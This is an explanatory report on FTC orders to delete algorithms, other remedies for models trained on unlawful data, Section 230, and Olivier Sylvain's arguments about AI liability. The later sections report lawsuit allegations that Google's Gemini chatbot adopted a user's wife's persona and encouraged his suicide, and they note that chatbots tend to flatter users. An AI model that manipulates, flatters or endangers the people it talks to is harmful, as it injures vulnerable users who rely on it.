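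The companies in the table agreed to their orders, except Cambridge Analytica, which had already shut down and did not contest the case. Judges signed several of the settlements, but no company asked them to decide whether the FTC could require deletion. Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on the remedy, and no statute, regulation or agency guidance on when it is appropriate. A rule on commercial surveillance might have settled some of these questions.

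Texas also asked a court to order algorithms deleted when it sued Meta over face recognition, and *The New York Times* asked a court to order OpenAI's models destroyed in its copyright suit. Copyright law gives the newspaper a firmer basis than the FTC has, because it expressly lets courts order the destruction of items used to make unlawful copies.

### How much should a company have to destroy?

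Wilf-Townsend supports deletion in some cases but objects to the words "in whole or in part". He calls the result a "no bad bytes" rule because a single unlawful record in the training data would be enough to require deleting the entire model. If the broker's model drew on a thousand apps and only the weather app had misled its users, the broker would still have to destroy the whole model.

The problem is worse for large language models. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Wilf-Townsend calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009 percent of that. Ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit that came from the wrong, but if it had been illegal to use Shakespeare, the rule would require OpenAI to delete a model that cost tens of millions of dollars and owed almost none of its value to him.

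He compares the situation to a building that extends over a neighbour's boundary. Courts usually won't order it demolished if the intrusion is small, removal would be very costly and the builder did not know. He wants courts to ask similar questions about models: how much of the value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the company was, who would be harmed by deleting or keeping the model, and whether a milder remedy would work.

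This is sensible in principle, but Kaminski points out that it creates a new valuation problem. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation. Working out how much of a model's value came from particular data is perhaps even harder. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's orders so far were plausibly proportionate. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built specialised tools mainly from the data in dispute. He worries that private plaintiffs, who have less reason for restraint than a public agency, will demand deletion from the maker of a general-purpose model.

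Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, thinks the FTC has combined two different remedies that look alike. As Kaminski summarises her article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, one kind of deletion responds to how a company got its training data, as in the Everalbum case. The other responds to what a system does to people and is closer to a product recall. A recall does not require wrongdoing by the maker, and it usually starts with milder steps such as warnings or repairs.

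The Rite Aid case falls awkwardly between the two. The FTC objected to how the company used face recognition, which sounds like a reason for a recall, but it ordered the deletion of models developed from customers' photos. If the vendors had trained their software on other pictures, they could still sell it to another chain. The order might then eliminate a harmless model developed from the photos but not the one that had misidentified people. Lee argues more generally that because several companies may contribute to one AI system, deletion can miss the company responsible and hurt others that relied on the model for different purposes.

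The most thorough alternative is to retrain the model without the unlawful data, which removes the data's influence but can cost nearly as much as building the model did. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid that expense by altering a trained model so that it "forgets" particular information, but it does not yet work reliably. In a 2024 evaluation that Wilf-Townsend cites, Weijia Shi and colleagues found that unlearning methods generally failed to prevent leaks of private data and could make the model worse at other tasks.

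A court could instead order a company to fine-tune the model (train it a little further to change its behaviour) or filter its outputs. Both are cheaper, but a determined user may get around them, and the company keeps whatever it gained from the data. For copyright, Wilf-Townsend suggests a compulsory fee each time a model produces something too close to a protected work, though someone would have to decide what counts as too close. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast in August 2026, Frazier and Lee (2026) also discussed training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular data contributed to a model. Reliable estimates would make Wilf-Townsend's test much easier to apply.

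No remedy works well once a company has released a model's weights to the public. A court can order the company to delete its own copy, but not the copies that thousands of other people have downloaded.

### What lasted after Khan

The latest deletion orders on Wilf-Townsend's list, against the data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, date from January 13, 2025, a week before the change of administration. The FTC seems to have become less enthusiastic about the remedy since. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference in March 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Companies are very likely to bring up his remark in settlement talks, although it is not a decision by the agency. Deletion still has support outside the FTC. The Knight-Georgetown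 Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a guide for litigators, courts and policymakers published in May, recommends data deletion and disgorgement, among other remedies, for harms from social media and AI chatbots.

The clearest reversal concerned Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases. The five commissioners supported four of them unanimously but split 3–2 over Rytr. The majority objected that its feature for writing customer reviews could turn a few words from a user into a review full of invented details. The order barred the company from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then one of the two Republican commissioners, dissented. He argued that the tool had lawful uses and that the Commission should not ban it just because a customer might use it to commit fraud.

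In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the Commission set aside the Rytr order, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation of the FTC Act and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Ferguson had a reasonable point about the evidence. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC had described real people whom employees searched and threw out of shops, but against Rytr it relied mostly on what users might do with the reviews. The best answer from the majority that had approved the order was that a tool that invents a customer's experience has few honest uses. The reversal makes it harder for the FTC to hold the maker of an AI tool responsible for its customers' fraud, but it has much less effect on cases against companies that themselves deceive or injure consumers.

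Ferguson's FTC has also continued to assume that the FTC Act already applies to AI, as Khan had said in 2023. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI. That autumn it made statements on companies' liability for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and began an inquiry into AI developers.

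## What has Sylvain argued about AI and data since leaving the FTC?

Sylvain has kept arguing for limits on technology companies since 2023. He mainly argues that US law lets these companies profit from designs they know to be harmful, and that AI companies now want the same leniency. Interviewers and publishers have summarised this argument more often than they have quoted him. The best record of his own words is a podcast interview of June 24, 2026, in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 876 transcript* (2026), which was generated by software and may contain small errors.

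### Doubts about consent

After leaving the FTC, Sylvain began an essay on consumer consent. The Knight First Amendment Institute said it raised "substantial doubts" about whether consent works when companies track people online so widely. The essay followed two binding decisions by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.

The institute did not name the decisions, but they probably concerned personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, had relied on its contract with users as the legal basis for using their data to personalise ads. The board rejected that basis, and Ireland's regulator fined Meta €390 million in January 2023, according to Brookings' *The European Data Protection Board goes after tech's personalized ad business model*. People could refuse the contract only by staying off Facebook. Guggenberger (2024),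 in *Consent as Friction*, calls this "surveillance by adhesion" and notes that until recently the platforms did not offer a more private version even to people willing to pay.

One reply to Sylvain is that the law could make consent work better. Guggenberger writes that after a European court ruling in July 2023, the platforms had to either give up personalised advertising or get users' informed consent. Consent means much more if users can refuse and still use the service. But this doesn't solve the "dramatic information asymmetry" between companies and consumers that Sylvain stressed in the podcast interview. Even a user who can refuse a clearly described use of her data can hardly judge what a company might infer from ten years of it.

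Khan and two former FTC colleagues, Samuel Levine and Stephanie Nguyen, took a similar view in a 2025 article, urging the agency to use its unfairness power against data abuses instead of relying on notice and choice. The best argument on the other side is that some consumers understand the bargain well enough and would rather give up data than pay for a service, and a limit that applies whether or not they agree takes that option away.

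### Did Section 230 protect speech or a business model?

Sylvain's book *Reclaiming the Internet* came out in March 2026. Its publisher describes it as an indictment of how big technology companies cloak "ruthless commercial exploitation in the language of free speech".

In the interview, he traced the problem to the 1990s, when writers such as the internet activist John Perry Barlow imagined that users would govern the internet themselves. The idea appealed to Sylvain then, and he said "there's a libertarian in me somewhere". But he thinks the Supreme Court was wrong to write it into law in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), which compared internet users to pamphleteers. Congress had already gone further with Section 230. A person defamed in a printed letter to the editor can sue the newspaper, but Section 230 usually stops her from suing a website over a reader's comment.

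As a result, he argues, nobody looked closely at the business model that emerged in the early 2000s, in which companies make money by holding people's attention. He blames Congress more than the companies. "The fatal error is ours," he said in a quotation that opens Keen On's *How to Reclaim the Internet*, a podcast host's summary of another interview. He added that only the gun industry has similar protection. A 2005 federal law does shield gun makers and sellers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, but vaccine makers also have special protection from injury suits. Unlike the gun law, the vaccine protection comes with a public fund that compensates people who are harmed.

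The podcast's two hosts gave him the strongest objection to weakening Section 230. Jeff Jarvis, who had launched websites for a newspaper group, said the group would never have let the public post on them if it had been liable for the posts. Leo Laporte, who runs a forum, a chat room and a small social network without making money from them, said he would shut them down if Section 230 were weakened. The law usually ends lawsuits over users' posts early, and he said he could not afford to defend even one.

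Sylvain answered that the First Amendment also protects a site's choices about what to carry. That is true, but Laporte pointed out that he would have to go to court to prove it. Sylvain accepted that his approach would deter some services, but said he had "a hunch" that companies would have found ways to manage the risk because there was so much money to make. He may be right about YouTube, but that doesn't help a volunteer, and his case is least developed on small services. He was also reluctant to keep Section 230 only for small companies, because young companies can also make dangerous design choices, which tend to last.

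### Autoplay as product design

For about ten years, Sylvain has argued that courts should still let Section 230 block complaints about what users post, but not complaints about how a company built its service. He does not want to abolish Section 230, and he said courts might be able to fix much of the problem without changing the statute.

He gave two examples. Armslist, an online gun marketplace, successfully used Section 230 as a defence after a domestic abuser without a licence got a gun through the site, because a user had written the listing. Snap, on the other hand, had to face a suit over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which teenage boys could be expected to use while driving. No user's post was to blame for that. (Laporte said he had used the filter on a Japanese bullet train, so it had harmless uses too.)

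Autoplay and endless scrolling are closer to the speed filter, because the company chooses them and they work the same way whatever the next video is. Sylvain also emphasised what companies knew, saying that Facebook did not heed internal reports warning that its service was hurting some girls. In his view, ordinary negligence and product liability law can already deal with foreseeable harm.

Laporte compared recommendations to an editor's choices for a front page and said a service without them would be worse. Sylvain agreed that people like them and was not sure that a recommendation should make a company liable in any given case. But he objected that Section 230 had kept courts from considering the question.

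The free-speech objection is that plaintiffs can use "design" claims to sue over content. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, describes a suit by a family who said Netflix's algorithm had pushed a series about a teenager's suicide to vulnerable children. The court rejected it because "Without the content, there would be no claim." Claims about endless scrolling pass this useful test more easily than claims about recommendations do, though the harm from an endless feed also depends on how engaging its videos are.

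In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable for harm to young users. Sylvain saw the verdicts as positive, according to *Olivier Sylvain Wants to Reclaim the Internet from Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026). In June, he expected the companies to appeal, including on whether Section 230 protects them.

### The same argument for AI

In the words of Keen On's host, Sylvain thinks the "same Nineties playbook" of innovation, user control and free speech is now being used for AI. On TWiT, Sylvain himself said companies had deployed chatbots "before they were ready" because they were racing each other, although they knew the chatbots tended to flatter users and were likely to cause harm.

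The comparison with the 1990s is legally weaker because a chatbot composes its own answers instead of carrying other people's posts. AI companies therefore have less reason to expect Section 230 to protect them. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, warns that leaving generative AI outside Section 230 could hold back innovation and deprive consumers of useful tools. Jarvis made a related point by comparing AI to the printing press, a general machine whose maker cannot predict every use.

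Sylvain partly agreed. He wants courts to decide case by case whether the developer, the company deploying the model or the user is responsible. When Jarvis asked whether developers must design for rare cases, he said some of those cases could perhaps be excused. This approach leaves AI companies with little certainty, but it falls far short of making them liable for every harm.

His claim about early release still rests largely on allegations. The latest is in a suit filed on November 4, 2026 on behalf of a 13-year-old girl. According to her lawyers' page, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the suit alleges that Google's executives knew the Gemini model they released in December 2025 was the most dangerous yet but rushed it out to catch up with competitors. Internal documents proving this would support Sylvain's claim much better than the pace of competition alone.

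### The Gemini case

Keen On's host also writes that a young man killed himself after a Gemini chatbot told him to, and that Google invoked the First Amendment in its defence. The man is evidently Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died in October 2025 and whose father sued Google on March 4, 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), the suit alleges that over about two months Gemini took on the persona of Gavalas's wife, sent him on armed "missions" near Miami's airport, and encouraged him to die so that he could join it. Google said that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

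So the first half of the podcast summary states an allegation as fact, and the second half was premature. Google had not filed an answer or a motion as of April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, and the summary was online by the start of May. On May 15, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). It then relied on the First Amendment, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

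Sylvain or the host may have been thinking of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Sylvain discussed in June. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character. The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025) reports that both companies argued the chatbot's output was protected speech.

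### Are a chatbot's words speech or a product?

The *Garcia* court let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. It also let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

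The Gavalas family makes the broadest possible argument, that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). If courts accepted it, officials might have more power over what chatbots tell people. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns of a government "rewriting the past, shading the present". Sylvain has reason to take this risk seriously because, in the same TWiT interview, he called the current leadership of the Federal Communications Commission lawless and politically motivated.

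Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, makes the best case against product liability. Two people became so ill after following a mushroom guide that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because only the book's paper and binding, not its ideas, counted as a product. Courts used similar reasoning to reject suits blaming suicides on Dungeons & Dragons and an Ozzy Osbourne song. Tone fears that AI developers facing such suits would block whole subjects, including useful advice on health or home repairs.

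A mushroom guide gives every reader the same text and isn't tailored to who is reading, whereas Gemini allegedly adapted to one man for weeks. According to AI Law Wiki, the complaint alleges that his account triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags without any intervention. Tone accepts that a chatbot differs somewhat from a book and that repeated warnings to a developer could make harm more foreseeable, but he thinks courts should still hesitate to create a legal duty.

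Sylvain does not need the family's broad argument that the First Amendment has no place in AI cases. Making it would be awkward for him, because he already relies on the First Amendment to protect small websites. His emphasis on what a company knew is more promising, because a court could treat a chatbot's answers as speech and still hold its maker responsible for ignoring a known danger.

### Remedies

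Sylvain said he would like to narrow Section 230 so that companies are liable when they know their conduct is harmful. His model is copyright law, under which a site can avoid liability for a user's upload if it removes the material after a complaint. Jarvis and Laporte said people abuse this system with false claims. Sylvain agreed that such abuse is a real threat under a newer law on intimate images, but said other industries have always faced this kind of risk.

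The copyright model fits chatbots poorly because a video stays online until somebody complains, while a chatbot's answer appears once in a private conversation and may have done its harm before anyone else sees it. Courts would have to decide whether "knowing" means a general awareness that some users will be hurt, an automatic flag on one account, or an employee's actual knowledge. Google's referrals to a hotline show why this is hard, since they are evidence both that Google took care and that its system had detected danger.

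Product-safety duties would avoid some of this because they apply before anyone complains. Keen On's host reports that Sylvain wants the kind of regulation that car and toy makers already accept. On TWiT, Sylvain said he was "warm" to a duty of care like the one in the proposed Kids Online Safety Act. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

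The host's summary also includes data minimisation and purpose limitation, which the FTC had raised in its 2022 notice. The idea is that a company has less reason to keep people scrolling if it cannot turn their behaviour into data to sell or use for targeting. This would probably help, but less than the host implies. A company that sells advertisements next to cooking videos still earns more when people watch more videos, even if it has no data about the viewers. Data rules would therefore need to be combined with design rules.

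### His verdict on the FTC

Sylvain considers Khan's consumer protection work a success because it "opened the aperture for what is possible". As evidence, he said the current FTC also uses unfairness, "not just deception", and a law on online subscriptions. That is a fair point about the agency's legal tools, but the Rytr reversal shows that its current leaders use them more narrowly against AI companies. He did not mention algorithmic disgorgement, so the interview is not evidence that he shares the Commission's view of it.

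Sylvain called his role "mostly behind the scenes" and said he might explain in another book why "some of the things I would have loved to have seen didn't happen". He did not say whether the commercial surveillance rule was one of them.
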